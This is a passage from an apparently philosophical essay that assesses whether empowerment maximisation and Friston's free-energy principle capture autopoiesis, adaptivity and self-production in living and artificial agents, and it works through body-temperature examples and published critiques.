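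Guckelsberger and Salge themselves raise a different problem with the inference from zero empowerment to disorganisation. A switched-off robot has zero empowerment, but its parts are all still in place. They respond by distinguishing two senses of death. In the first, the agent can no longer recover on its own, although somebody else might revive it. In the second, which they call information-theoretic death, the agent has lost its organisation completely and no outside help can bring it back. Zero empowerment marks the first kind and, they argue, eventually leads to the second. When a system depends on many active processes, the loss of some makes others fail. An ordinary robot lasts longer, but it too will decay if nobody turns it back on.

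The distinction fits a patient whose heart has stopped, whom a paramedic can revive for a few minutes but nobody can revive the next day. It doesn't make the inference valid for the robot. A robot on a shelf corrodes, but so does one in use unless it repairs itself. Switching a robot off hastens its decay only if its activity was slowing that decay, which is true only of a system that was already precarious. Guckelsberger and Salge concede that maximising empowerment does not make an agent precarious. The link between zero empowerment and disorganisation therefore comes from an assumption about the agent's body, not from the empowerment formula.

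Even the first sense of death depends on the horizon, as with the patient under anaesthetic. A robot that has switched itself off after setting a timer to wake it also has zero empowerment over a short enough horizon, though it will recover without anyone's help.

### Second-order homeostasis

The next step in the argument is supposed to establish self-production. An ordinary homeostat regulates one variable but does not maintain itself. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm but does nothing about corrosion in its own wiring. Froese and Ziemke note that some descriptions of autopoiesis treat it as second-order homeostasis, in which the system also maintains the mechanism that regulates the variable.

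Guckelsberger and Salge find the same circularity in empowerment, which is an agent's capacity to act with perceptible effect. An agent has to act to maintain its empowerment, and by maintaining it, the agent preserves its capacity to keep doing so. They conclude that any system that keeps its empowerment above zero realises operational closure.

The agents that built dams and shelters against lava are a good test case, because their actions kept their empowerment above zero. Di Paolo and Thompson's test for closure involves disturbing processes, and the two obvious candidates in a block-world agent are the program that chooses its moves and the commands that carry them out. If the program stops choosing, the lava eventually reaches the agent and the commands stop working, so the commands depend on the program. But if the commands fail first, the program can go on calculating scores, all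 of them zero. Nothing the agent does in its world keeps the program running, so the dependence goes only one way and the loop is not closed. The agent on the endless grid is a simpler counterexample, because its empowerment stays the same forever even if it never moves.

A machine that feeds itself comes closer to self-production. Froese and Ziemke discuss EcoBot-II, a robot designed to run on fuel cells in which live microbes turn raw biomass into electricity. They deny that it has a metabolism of its own, because its builders imposed its need for a stable energy level. But they also imagine a version that forages well enough to keep itself going. Its foraging would feed the microbes and the microbes would power its foraging, forming a precarious closed loop in which each process would stop without the other. They attribute the resulting autonomy to this pattern of activity rather than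 to the robot.

If such a robot chose its moves by calculating empowerment, the calculation would also be part of the loop, since it would stop when the microbes starved. This is the most favourable case for Guckelsberger and Salge. But the loop closes because of how the robot gets its power, and it would also close if the robot followed a simple rule for finding food.

Preserving a capacity also differs from producing a body. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, criticise an attempt to interpret autopoiesis through Ashby's cybernetics, and their criticism applies to empowerment too. Ashby described fixed components that change state, whereas Maturana and Varela described components that the system's processes continually make and destroy. The empowerment formula fits Ashby's description because it starts from a given set of actions, a given set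 of sensor readings and the probabilities that connect them, and it has no term for making a motor or a sensor. López-Díaz and Gershenson write that processes in an autonomous system regenerate the constraints that channel them. A robot's motors and sensors constrain what it can do and perceive, so by this standard it would have to rebuild them, whereas it can keep its empowerment high just by not breaking them.

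Guckelsberger and Salge support the comparison with a quotation from Maturana and Varela, who called an autopoietic system homeostatic because it keeps its own organisation constant. An ellipsis in the quotation removes the qualification "or rather a relations-static". Di Paolo and colleagues, who quote the sentence in full, read those words as a warning that Maturana and Varela did not mean homeostasis in the usual sense. The omission matters because organisation is all or nothing, so it can't be regulated by degrees. Empowerment can, so the two can match at most at the point where both are lost. The cell without actions and the robot on the shelf show that they don't reliably coincide even there.

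All of this concerns the first of Maturana and Varela's two conditions. The second is that the system makes itself a distinct unity, and Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge that they have not shown this. They take the agent's boundary as given, and they cite Froese and Ziemke's remark that no test for the condition exists outside biochemistry. One can calculate empowerment for any boundary, whether it encloses a robot, its arm alone, or the robot and a trolley it is pushing, and nothing in the calculation identifies one of these as the self. Yet in their conclusion they describe empowerment-driven agents as autopoietic, which is more than their own discussion supports.

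### The windy bridge

The case for adaptivity is better. Froese and Ziemke assume that a living system is robust enough to survive a range of disturbances. Guckelsberger and Salge want to allow for artificial agents that are either intact or destroyed, with nothing in between. They argue that such an agent can still tell safer situations from riskier ones, such as when it crosses a narrow bridge in a wind. The agent is equally intact anywhere on the bridge, but a gust is more likely to blow it off near the edge and leave it unable to act.

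By the calculation used for the robot on the ledge, an agent with four distinguishable moves has 1.9 bits of one-step empowerment in the middle of the bridge if the chance of a fall there is 5%, and 1.2 bits at the edge if the chance there is 40%. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore moves towards the middle. Without being told that edges are dangerous, it has distinguished a dangerous tendency from a safe one and acted on the difference, which is what Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity requires.

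Di Paolo's definition also covers a system's relation to its environment. On this point, Guckelsberger and Salge cite experiments in which Klyubin and colleagues evolved an agent's sensors and actuators using empowerment as the measure of fitness. They also claim that empowerment goes beyond the definition, because an agent that maximises it keeps improving its position even when no disaster is near. They suggest that adaptivity is very useful for sense-making but not strictly necessary, since the agent on the bridge can find some places better than others without any robustness to regulate. Froese and Ziemke would reject this conclusion.

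However, the gradient on the bridge reflects the agent's options, and it tracks danger only as long as more dangerous positions offer fewer options. If the edge offered enough extra moves, the agent would walk to it, just as the short-sighted robot chose the ledge. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) states the relationship more carefully than Guckelsberger and Salge do, saying that higher empowerment corresponds to greater integrity "in expectation", which allows for exceptions.

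A more awkward problem is that Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity applies to states close to the limit of viability, where the gradient can vanish. Guckelsberger and Salge cite the simulation of three agents sharing a food store as evidence that empowerment keeps agents alive when resources are scarce. But in that simulation a hungry agent could also starve beside food, because eating scored no better than idling. An organism that lost its preference for food when about to starve would fit Di Paolo's definition poorly.

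They also count it as an advantage that a single quantity serves both of Froese and Ziemke's principles, so an agent needs no extra layer for adaptivity. Some biologists and philosophers think regulation requires such a layer. In *Biological regulation*, Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015) distinguish regulation from simpler forms of compensation that are spread across a whole system. On their account, a dedicated subsystem triggers the response, and its dynamics are decoupled from those of the processes it regulates. A robot with a separate program for calculating empowerment could have such a subsystem. But then the program would regulate the body's behaviour while something else had to produce and repair the body, so a single quantity would no longer serve both principles.

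### Whether the value is the agent's own

Engineers and enactivists use "intrinsic" differently. In engineering, *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) informally defines intrinsic motivation as a set of algorithms that are derived directly from the dynamics of an organism and its environment and are not specifically learned. Empowerment fits this definition because it depends on the agent's own actions and sensors, needs no external goal, and is calculated the same way whether a sensor reading stands for light or for pain. Guckelsberger and Salge appeal to these features when they call empowerment "sufficiently intrinsic", though they grant that it is not truly emergent.

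Froese and Ziemke set a stricter standard, and an explicitly programmed empowerment function looks very much like the designed value systems they reject. The case for it is still stronger than the case for the hunger and thirst labels, because it has no fixed target, unlike the subsystems that Barandiaran and colleagues count as external constraints. If a robot loses an arm and its model reflects the loss, the value of every situation in which it would have used the arm changes. But the instruction to maximise empowerment stays fixed, and the body does nothing to maintain it. The designer also chooses the horizon, and with it how much risk the agent will take for extra options.

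A year later, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017) examined this problem in *Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity*. They imagine questioning The Painting Fool, a program that paints portraits, on the condition that it must answer truthfully. It painted a sitter in a certain way because a newspaper article had set its simulated mood. It was reading the newspaper because its programmer told it to. The programmer wanted it to have an interesting backstory so that it would seem more creative. None of these answers identifies a goal of the program's own. They accept that a motivation can be intrinsic by the formal definition and still not reflect the agent's goals. Questioning an agent that avoids lava would give much the same result. It avoids the lava because its empowerment would be zero there, and it responds to empowerment because somebody programmed it to.

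They give the same answer as Froese and Ziemke, that the reasons have to end in the agent's maintenance of its own existence. The 2016 paper already includes this condition, since it says that empowerment reflects genuine concern when the agent's existence is precarious. But other objectives would also reflect genuine concern under this condition. A hunger signal, for example, is grounded in survival if the body can really starve. Empowerment is more general than hunger, which is a good reason to use it, but it isn't any more the agent's own.

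Another proposal by Guckelsberger and Salge fits the stricter standard better. A designer could use the formula to search for environments in which self-producing systems arise and come to regulate themselves much as an empowerment maximiser would, rather than install it in an agent. No one would then have given the agent its value function. Used this way, empowerment could help find self-producing systems, but it does not explain how they produce themselves.

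Not everyone accepts that self-production would give a system purposes. *Living systems*, which contrasts classical autopoietic theory with its enactive successor, argues that the dynamics between organisms and their environments do not justify enactivists in attributing purposes to organisms. If that is right, it is misguided to search for an intrinsic value function for either bacteria or robots.

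An agent that maximises empowerment gets mixed results on the five questions that the two-molecule cell faced:

1. Does it explain how the system is produced? No. The calculation begins with a working body.
2. Does it explain how the boundary arises? No. Somebody has to decide what counts as the agent before there is anything to calculate.
3. Does it represent the threat of ceasing to exist? Only as a score of zero, which a living agent can also have. The dead agent's variables stay in the model, whereas McShaffrey and Beer delete them.
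4. Does it grade approaches to the limit? Often, and the agent can act on the grades, which the stationary cell could not. The grades mislead it when danger brings extra options, and they disappear when every option scores zero.
5. Does the norm belong to the system or to its designer? The values depend on the agent's own body and situation, but the instruction to maximise them comes from the designer.

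## How the free-energy principle gets from persistence to self-evidencing

The calculation of empowerment starts with a working agent and an instruction to maximise something. The free-energy principle is an account of how a thing must move and change, given only that it has lasted. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask what things must do if they exist, and contrast this with the usual question in biology, which is what things must do in order to exist.

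According to the free-energy principle, a thing that persists keeps moving towards the states that are typical of it, and this movement can be described as inference about its surroundings. Most steps in the argument are standard physics. The disputes are about how often the assumptions hold and how much describing the movement as inference adds.

### From persistence to a steady state

A healthy person's temperature, heart rate and blood sugar change all day, but they keep returning to the same narrow ranges. Over a long enough period, the share of time the body spends in each condition settles to a fixed value, and we can treat these shares as probabilities. A steady state is a probability distribution that stays the same while the body keeps changing. *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) assumes that the shares settle, a property called ergodicity. No living body stays in its steady state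 forever, but later versions of the argument require the distribution to hold only for as long as the thing exists.

The mathematics starts from an equation for how the state *x* changes:

*dx/dt = f(x) + ω*,

where the flow *f(x)* is the predictable part of the motion and *ω* stands for random fluctuations. On their own, the fluctuations would spread the states further and further apart. If the distribution *p(x)* is to hold steady, the flow has to bring them back. This makes it possible to write the flow in terms of surprisal, the negative logarithm of a state's probability:

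*surprisal(x) = −ln p(x)*
*f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇surprisal(x)*.

The rarer a state is, the higher its surprisal. The symbol ∇ stands for the slope, which points in the direction where surprisal rises fastest. *Γ* is the strength of the fluctuations, and because of the minus sign, its part of the flow lowers surprisal, moving the system towards more probable states. *Q* makes the system circulate among equally probable states. (The equation leaves out a correction that vanishes when *Q* is constant.) Friston compares the combined motion to walking up a winding path that circles a mountain on the way to the top.

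Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person's core temperature *T* follows a normal distribution with a mean of 37 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Its surprisal is then 2(*T* − 37)² + 0.23, measured in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. The surprisal is 0.23 at 37 °C, 2.23 at 38 °C and 8.23 at 39 °C. Only the differences matter, since working in Fahrenheit would shift all three figures by the same amount. If *Γ* is 0.05 square degrees per hour, the flow is −0.2(*T* − 37), so a person at 39 °C cools at 0.4 °C an hour. With only one variable, there is no circulation. "Descending surprisal" here means returning to the usual temperature, faster from further away.

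### The blanket between inside and outside

So far the equations describe a whole system and draw no line between a thing and its surroundings. Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, draws the line with a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a thing's internal states from external ones statistically. Somebody who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside:

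*p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) · p(external | blanket)*.

The blanket consists of sensory states, which internal states do not influence, and active states, which external states do not influence. Friston treats a cell's membrane as the sensory states and the protein filaments just beneath it as the active states.

In 2013 Friston argued that Markov blankets are almost inevitable wherever forces act only over short distances, because distant regions can then affect each other only through whatever lies between them. He argued that a candle flame has no blanket, because escaping gas destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once. By 2019 he was describing nested blankets at every scale, including the surfaces of planets, people and single cells.

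The blanket has a consequence that Friston calls curious. The flow of the cell's internal and active states does not depend on external states, yet it descends a surprisal that depends on them. The cell behaves as if it knew its place in a world it cannot access directly. This is possible because, given the state of the blanket, some external states are more likely than others. Averaging over external states with those probabilities leaves the surprisal of the cell's own internal and blanket states, and the flow descends that surprisal.

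### Variational free energy

The free-energy principle gets from motion to inference by pairing internal states with probability distributions. Each blanket state is associated with a most likely internal state and a distribution over external states. The internal state can therefore stand for the distribution, as the position of a needle on a kitchen scale stands for a weight. The literature calls this distribution a belief, without implying awareness. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that they stipulate this pairing.

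Suppose the blanket is in state *s*, which counts as an observation, and let *q(η)* be the belief about the external state *η*. Variational free energy is then

*F = −ln p(s) + D[q(η) ‖ p(η|s)]*.

The first term is the surprisal of the observation. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, *D[q ‖ p] = Σ q ln(q/p)*, which measures how far one distribution is from another. (The quantity *d(a)* in the calculation of empowerment was also a KL divergence.) Here it compares the belief with *p(η|s)*, the distribution a perfect reasoner would hold after the observation. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so *F* is never lower than surprisal.

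In the case of body temperature, the thing in question is the part of the brain that regulates temperature. The core of the body is external to it, nerve signals are its sensory states, and the commands that produce sweating are its active states. The brain has access only to a reading of the core temperature, which has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The usual temperature, 37 °C, is as reliable a guide as the reading, so the best estimate is halfway between the two. The example also assumes that the belief always has the right spread, so only its average can be wrong.

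| Situation | Reading (°C) | Believed temperature (°C) | KL divergence | Surprisal | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, belief not yet updated | 39 | 37 | 4.00 | 4.57 | 8.57 |
| Fever, belief updated | 39 | 38 | 0 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| Partly cooled, belief updated | 38 | 37.5 | 0 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Back to normal | 37 | 37 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Changing the belief reduces the KL divergence but not the surprisal, since the reading is still 39 °C. Only an action that changes the reading, such as sweating, reduces the surprisal. In this framework, perception and action are therefore two ways of lowering free energy.

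Surprisal is the quantity that matters, but *F* is used in its place because it is easier to calculate. Calculating the surprisal of a reading requires adding up its probability over every external state that could have caused it, which is infeasible when there are many possible causes. *F* can also be written as the average of ln *q(η)* − ln *p(η, s)* under the belief, which requires only the belief and the model. A computer can therefore minimise *F* by search instead of calculating the full sum.

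### Evidence for one's own existence

In statistics, the evidence for a model is the probability that the data have under it. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lowering one raises the other. In the example, a reading of 37 °C is about 55 times as probable as a reading of 39 °C, so when the fever passes, the evidence for a model of this body as one that stays near 37 °C rises by the same factor. Friston and his co-authors call this self-evidencing, a term they take from the philosopher Jakob Hohwy's *The Self-Evidencing Brain* (2016). Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) give the boldest version of the idea in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, where they write that anything that exists is actively seeking evidence for its existence.

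The "model" in self-evidencing is only the system's steady-state distribution, which describes how much time the system spends in each state. Gathering evidence for one's own existence, in this sense, means being in the states one usually occupies, and it doesn't imply a motive, although the phrase sounds as if it does.

An older version of the argument held that a system that failed to minimise free energy could not exist, because its sensory states would disperse without limit, and that organisms must therefore minimise it. In 2013 Friston called this argument somewhat tautological and argued instead that any system that exists will *appear* to minimise free energy. This newer version describes how a surviving system can look to an observer, and it doesn't imply that the system would have perished had it behaved differently. The older version is still in use. McCulloch (2025), in *Self-Evidencing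 Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition*, takes the principle to mean that self-organising systems must minimise free energy to persist.

### Does it explain survival?

A sealed bottle of water in an incubator set to 37 °C could vary in temperature as much as the person does and return to 37 °C at the same rate. Its surprisal would then be the same function, and the water would descend it in the same way. The bottle's inactivity doesn't disqualify it, since Friston, Da Costa and Parr allow blankets that have no active states. Yet the person stays warm by burning food and shivering, while the bottle stays warm because the incubator heats it. An explanation of why the person is still alive has to include the food and the shivering, but these make no difference to the equation.

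The reasoning is circular if it is taken as an explanation. Some states are more probable than others because the flow leads to them, and surprisal is calculated from those probabilities, so saying that the flow leads to states of low surprisal doesn't explain what causes the flow. Low surprisal also doesn't imply good health. If an illness held somebody at 39 °C for long enough, 39 °C would become the typical temperature and recovery would be surprising.

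Friston and colleagues concede much of this. They call the principle almost tautological and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, a general rule used to derive the path of a moving object. They say that neither is a theory that an experiment could refute. They grant that the free-energy principle is probably not useful in itself, just as the principle of least action does not help anyone throw a ball. People often say that the free-energy principle explains why living things resist disorder. Friston and colleagues call this "disingenuous", partly because the derivation would apply just as well to things whose states are highly disordered.

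To pick out living things, proponents of the free-energy principle also require that random fluctuations in a thing's own states be very small. Such things respond predictably to their surroundings and tend to move in cycles, as hearts and lungs do. But the condition also fits planets, which follow their orbits very predictably and do nothing to stay in existence.

The derivation is also symmetrical. Friston and colleagues point out that if you swap the labels "internal" and "external", you can describe the surroundings as tracking the thing. If the brain gathers evidence for a model of itself by tracking the body's temperature, the body does the same by tracking the brain. This symmetry is harmless in a description of how two coupled systems come to match each other, but an account of how an organism secures its own survival also has to capture the fact that the organism can die while its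 surroundings carry on, and the derivation leaves this out.

The description still has value. Physicists routinely use the principle of least action, and treating a brain as a device for inference has suggested many models of perception and movement. But the inference from "it exists" to "it acts as if to secure its existence" is valid only because of the words "as if". How the organism actually stays in its typical states remains a question for physiology.

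### A principle and a recipe

In their reply to critics, Friston, Da Costa and Parr describe the principle on its own as "just a theoretical exercise" and say it becomes more interesting when engineers use it to build something. The engineer writes down a generative model, a joint probability distribution over external states and the observations they cause. A computer then works out the motion that descends the model's free energy. This is the basis of active inference, a method for building agents. Agents that plan ahead also score possible courses of action using a related quantity called expected free energy.

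Under the free-energy principle, the theorist derives the distribution from the system's behaviour, whereas in active inference the designer chooses the distribution and the behaviour follows from it. If the designer gives high probability to readings near 37 °C, the agent will act to bring its readings there, whether or not 39 °C would harm it.

A handwriting simulation by Friston and colleagues shows how much an agent's behavior depends on the generative model its designer writes. The agent has a jointed arm that obeys ordinary mechanics, but its generative model describes a set of points that take turns attracting its finger, with timing taken from equations for predator and prey populations. The agent predicts what it would feel if each point in turn were pulling its finger, and its joints move to make those predictions come true. The false belief that something is pulling the finger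 therefore acts as an instruction to write, and the finger traces what looks like a string of letters.

The free-energy principle therefore doesn't give anything a drive. Describing recovery from a fever as self-evidencing doesn't give the patient a new motive, just as the principle of least action doesn't give a thrown ball one. An active inference agent does have an objective that guides its behavior, but the designer chooses that objective and writes it into the model. The handwriting agent, for example, will keep writing, though nothing in its model concerns survival.

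McCulloch's paper shows how easily the two get mixed up. He presents a neural network as proof that the principle can be turned into an algorithm, and he writes that its loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, emerges from the physics of persistence. But the loss compares the network's output with a target, and he interprets it as an approximation to free energy. After losing 75% of its structure, the network recovered to within 4.7 times its baseline error. This result is about learning, because a network with a high loss makes bad predictions but doesn't fall apart.

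### Objections to the derivation

Even as a description, the principle applies only where its assumptions hold. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) identifies gaps in the 2013 derivation. One gap is that the derivation conflates the absence of direct influence between inside and outside with their statistical independence given the blanket. The paper shows that neither condition implies the other.

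Friston, Da Costa and Parr accepted this. They replied that the principle covers only systems that meet both conditions, and that earlier papers had not said so, which made much of the critique understandable. They set out a form of the flow that guarantees both conditions, and rejected the counterexamples because those systems do not have this form. The derivation holds with this restriction, but it now applies only to systems of a certain form rather than to almost everything with short-range forces. How many real things have that form remains an open question.

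Biehl and colleagues also pointed out that the KL divergence can be arbitrarily large, so *F* may be far above surprisal. The reply is that its size doesn't matter as long as it stays constant, because only slopes affect the flow. In the body-temperature example, if the believed temperature were always half a degree too high, *F* would be exactly 1 nat above surprisal at every reading, and the two would have the same slope. But if the belief were stuck at 37 °C, *F* would rise twice as steeply as surprisal. Friston, Da Costa and Parr admit that nothing guarantees a constant gap.

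*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), an earlier preprint of Friston, Da Costa and Parr's reply, concludes that the principle's claim is only that one can always read systems reaching a steady state as approximating a kind of approximate inference, not that these systems minimise variational free energy. This is considerably weaker than the usual summary of the principle.

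Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how many systems meet the principle's assumptions. They studied the simplest systems that could meet them, with linear equations and weak connections between the parts, because these allow exact calculations. They doubted that assumptions that failed in these systems would hold in something as complex as an organism.

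Aguilera and colleagues found that Markov blankets are rarer than they seem. For example, a wall with heating pipes in it might warm the rooms on both sides, while the rooms hardly affect the wall. If the heating was on an hour ago but has since gone off, the wall may now be cold while both rooms are still warm. Someone who knows only that the wall is cold can then learn something about one room by visiting the other. The wall is the only connection between the rooms, but its present state does not make them independent, because its past state still affects the temperature of both. In the linear systems, the resulting link between inside and outside depends on products of two connection strengths, so it is slight when the connections are very weak. They accept that a blanket can then be a fair approximation.

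The other requirement is harder to meet. The flow follows the slope of free energy only if its circulating part, *Q*, does not link the different groups of states. This condition fails for most choices of connections, however weak. Among systems with two-way connections, it holds when external, sensory, active and internal states form a chain in which each link is equally strong in both directions. For example, an eye would have to influence a lamp as much as the lamp influences the eye. Organisms have many one-way influences, and Aguilera and colleagues argue that organisms need these influences to regulate what passes in and out. Friston, Da Costa and Parr allow some circulation, such as between internal and active states, but Aguilera and colleagues report similar problems for that version.

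Their last objection is that the derivation concerns the average flow for a given state of the blanket, which can differ from what any individual system does. In one two-variable example, the system spirals in towards a resting point while the average flow points away from it. In a six-variable simulation, a quantity that followed the average flow wandered off at random, while the most likely external state, which it was supposed to track, did not. Enactivists consider it a deeper fault that such averages lose a system's history.

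Friston, Da Costa and Parr had already said that the interpretation as inference holds only on average. They consider this unremarkable because neuroscientists routinely average many recordings of a brain's response to a stimulus, since single recordings are too noisy to read. The comparison is fair up to a point, but averaged recordings still show roughly what the brain does after each stimulus, whereas the average flow in the spiral example points in the wrong direction.

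In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) welcomed the critique and accepted that earlier papers had been ambiguous about how a system's most likely state moves. But they argued that Aguilera and colleagues had misinterpreted surprisal and free energy, especially their slopes and minima.

A larger disagreement concerns complicated systems. Aguilera and colleagues expect stronger and nonlinear connections to make blankets less likely, since they add more terms that would have to cancel. Supporters of the principle expect the opposite. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, describes a "sparse coupling conjecture" that blankets appear in systems with enough variables and enough nonlinearity, provided inside and outside have no direct connection. The conjecture has only partial proofs so far. Since organisms are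 large and nonlinear, much of the principle's claim to apply to them depends on it, at least in the version based on steady states.

### Paths instead of states

Supporters have since moved to a version that doesn't need the conjecture. *Life as we know it* and most of the papers after it assign probabilities to states at a given moment. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), by Friston and six co-authors, assigns them to whole paths, the sequences of states that a system passes through over some period. This version doesn't assume that a steady state exists or that it would take a particular form.

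The surprisal of a path, given its starting point, is its action. Leaving out a constant and a small correction, the action for a single variable is

*A = ∫ (dx/dt − f(x))² / 4Γ dt*.

The action of a path adds up how far the motion departs from the flow at each moment. In the temperature example, the flow cools a person at 39 °C by 0.4 °C an hour. If the temperature instead stays at 39 °C for an hour, the action is 0.8 nats. A path that follows the flow exactly has an action of zero, so it is the most probable path, also called the path of least action.

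Working with paths solves the problem of the heated wall. Someone who knows the wall's temperature throughout the day and how warm the rooms were at the start learns nothing more about one room by visiting the other. Friston and colleagues show that, in general, a blanket over paths follows directly if external states do not act on internal or active states and internal states do not act on external or sensory ones. Da Costa, who used blankets over states in his earlier research, now considers paths the proper way to define a thing's boundary.

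The most rigorous version of the principle still assumes that random fluctuations at one moment are unrelated to those at the next. Da Costa considers this assumption reasonable for molecules but unsuitable for larger biological systems, where the fluctuations usually come from other processes that have their own patterns over time. A version without the assumption exists, but he considers it less rigorous.

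The move to paths also weakens the connection with survival. In the original argument, a thing had typical states it kept returning to, and low surprisal meant being in one of them. Without a steady state, there may be no such states. For Friston and colleagues, a thing then exists in the sense that it can be distinguished from everything else, whether or not it lasts. If someone is stranded in the snow without shelter, the flow itself lowers their body temperature, so the path of least action is the one on which they freeze to death. To reconnect the principle with survival, one has to specify which paths count as staying alive.

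## Whether minimising free energy amounts to autopoiesis

Minimising free energy is not the same thing as autopoiesis, though many supporters of the free-energy principle think it is, and so believe the principle already describes what staying alive involves. By Di Paolo and colleagues' count, more than two dozen articles had connected the principle with autopoiesis or enactivism by 2022, and a few claimed that it had absorbed the older theory. Equating the two is attractive because enactivists have careful definitions but little mathematics. One can sometimes describe an autopoietic system as minimising free energy, once one has established on other grounds that it is autopoietic.

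### The case for a match

Friston connected free-energy minimisation to autopoiesis in 2013, in *Life as we know it*. He wrote that any system with a steady state and a Markov blanket "will appear to actively maintain its structural and dynamical integrity", since its active states seem to stop its other states from dispersing. He saw this as a kind of homeostasis, and Maturana and Varela had described autopoietic systems as homeostatic. A paper he co-wrote in 2020 calls a system's internal and blanket states autopoietic because their own flow maintains their probability distribution.

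In 2018 the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, working with Friston and others, extended the argument to boundaries. A cell can produce its parts only because a membrane holds them together, so they proposed thinking of living as the conservation of a boundary, which they identified with the cell's Markov blanket. In 2021 Maxwell Ramstead and colleagues drew the general conclusion that Markov blankets provide a statistical version of operational closure, which they found "fairly straightforward".

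In a separate 2018 paper, Kirchhoff argued that the free-energy principle improves on autopoiesis. Maturana and Varela explained an organism mainly by how its parts produce one another, which leaves unclear why it would respond to its surroundings. Under the free-energy principle, an organism's internal states track its environment, and it acts to stay away from the limits of its viability. Kirchhoff concluded that the principle includes adaptivity "from the very beginning", whereas Di Paolo had to add it to autopoiesis later. But he thought the principle can't account for how things come to have meaning for an organism.

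### Persistence and production

Di Paolo and colleagues object that Friston's equations describe persistence, which even a crystal has, and that nothing in them corresponds to self-production. The equations assume that a system in its steady state stays there, without requiring its components to produce one another. Friston may have noticed this difficulty, because he concedes in the 2013 paper that minimising entropy isn't enough to distinguish an organism from a petrified stone.

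The best reply is that the principle was never meant to explain production. Albarracin and Sakthivadivel (2025), in *Resilience and adaptability in self-evidencing systems*, work within the free-energy framework, yet they call the principle a tautology and stress that it assumes a "thing" at the outset. Bogotá, in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*, similarly defends combining the two theories on the view that the principle describes living systems probabilistically but doesn't explain what life is. Such a description can leave out production without being wrong, but this reply gives up the claim that the principle entails autopoiesis.

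Kathryn Nave, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues in her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) that the description leaves out the most important thing about organisms. Her criticism extends to the whole cybernetic tradition, according to New Books Network's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"*. That tradition treats guided missiles and animals alike as systems that use feedback to stay stable when disturbed. Nave objects that organisms are inherently unstable. A missile can sit in storage for years, but an organism has to keep replacing its materials even if nothing disturbs it.

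The two-molecule cell shows how the mathematics leaves out this turnover. At the cell's resting point, its reactions make about 0.69 units of the first molecule per unit of time, and the same amount decays. The free-energy principle uses only the flow, which is the difference between these two rates and is zero here. Suppose a pump adds inert molecules to a tube or removes them, and is programmed to produce the same net change as the cell's chemistry at every concentration. With the same random fluctuations, the tube and the cell would have the same steady state and the same surprisal, even though only the cell makes its own molecules.

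Friston acknowledged a related problem in 2019. Structures far from equilibrium constantly exchange matter and energy with their surroundings, which is hard to reconcile with a Markov blanket made up of a fixed set of states. He left the problem unresolved and assumed, for simplicity, that the blanket is well defined over a suitable period.

Nave looks instead to constraint closure, which she discusses in The Transmitter's *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized?* In theoretical biology, a constraint is a structure that channels a process and remains after the process ends. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction without becoming part of the product. A system has constraint closure if its constraints depend on one another for their production and repair, as when a cell's enzymes help to make its other enzymes. Constraint closure resembles operational closure,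 but it separates the matter that passes through an organism from the structures that direct that matter, so it can explain how an organism keeps the same organisation while replacing nearly all of its material.

The philosopher Justin Garson has put forward counterexamples to constraint closure too. Rider (2024), in *Closure of constraints as a theoretical model*, argues that biologists should judge the model by how well it guides experiments, not by these counterexamples, because every model idealises. Friston's supporters could defend the free-energy principle in the same way. That would be a good defence of the principle as a modelling tool, but not of the claim that minimising free energy amounts to being autopoietic.

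### Blankets and living boundaries

Di Paolo and colleagues see no straightforward route between operational closure and Markov blankets. Operational closure describes how processes keep one another going, while a Markov blanket describes statistical dependencies between variables. An organism's own activity produces the processes that keep it distinct, whereas the theorist assumes the blanket before the derivation starts.

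They also doubt that organisms generally have blankets. Much of what keeps an organism distinct is deep inside it, such as immune responses, shivering, and the internal skeleton that holds a cell in shape. Water enters cells by osmosis, bacteria pass one another loops of DNA, and ionising radiation goes through the skin. The body often deals with an intrusion only after it has happened, as when it responds to an infection with a fever. A network can remain closed despite all this, but the blanket condition requires something between inside and outside.

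Radiation is a stronger example than water. Water has to pass through the membrane to enter a cell, so a modeller could include the membrane's state in the blanket. But a gamma ray can damage the DNA in a nucleus without leaving a trace in the membrane, so the inside of the cell would still depend on the outside even given the membrane's complete state.

The choice of blanket can also be arbitrary. Kirchhoff and colleagues modelled two pendulums hanging from a shared beam and treated the beam as the blanket between them. Vicente Raja and colleagues asked in 2021 why the atoms on each pendulum's surface couldn't serve as the blanket equally well. Nothing about the pendulums determines which choice is correct, so the modeller picks whichever is convenient.

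Bogotá thinks that critics and supporters have both misunderstood what a Markov blanket is. A membrane is a physical boundary and the limits of a closed network are an organisational one, and both exist whether or not anyone is modelling the cell. He argues that a Markov blanket exists only within a statistical model, so an organism cannot produce one. The modeller should first identify the closed network and then draw the blanket to match it. His example is *Euglena*, a single-celled organism that swims with a whip-like flagellum. In his model, the cell's outer covering provides the sensory states and the flagellum provides the active ones.

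This procedure gives a reason for putting the blanket in one place rather than another, which the pendulum model lacked. But Bogotá accepts that a modeller can draw a blanket only where the variables are conditionally independent, and closure doesn't guarantee that they are. The heated wall was the only connection between the two rooms, yet conditioning on its present temperature didn't make them independent.

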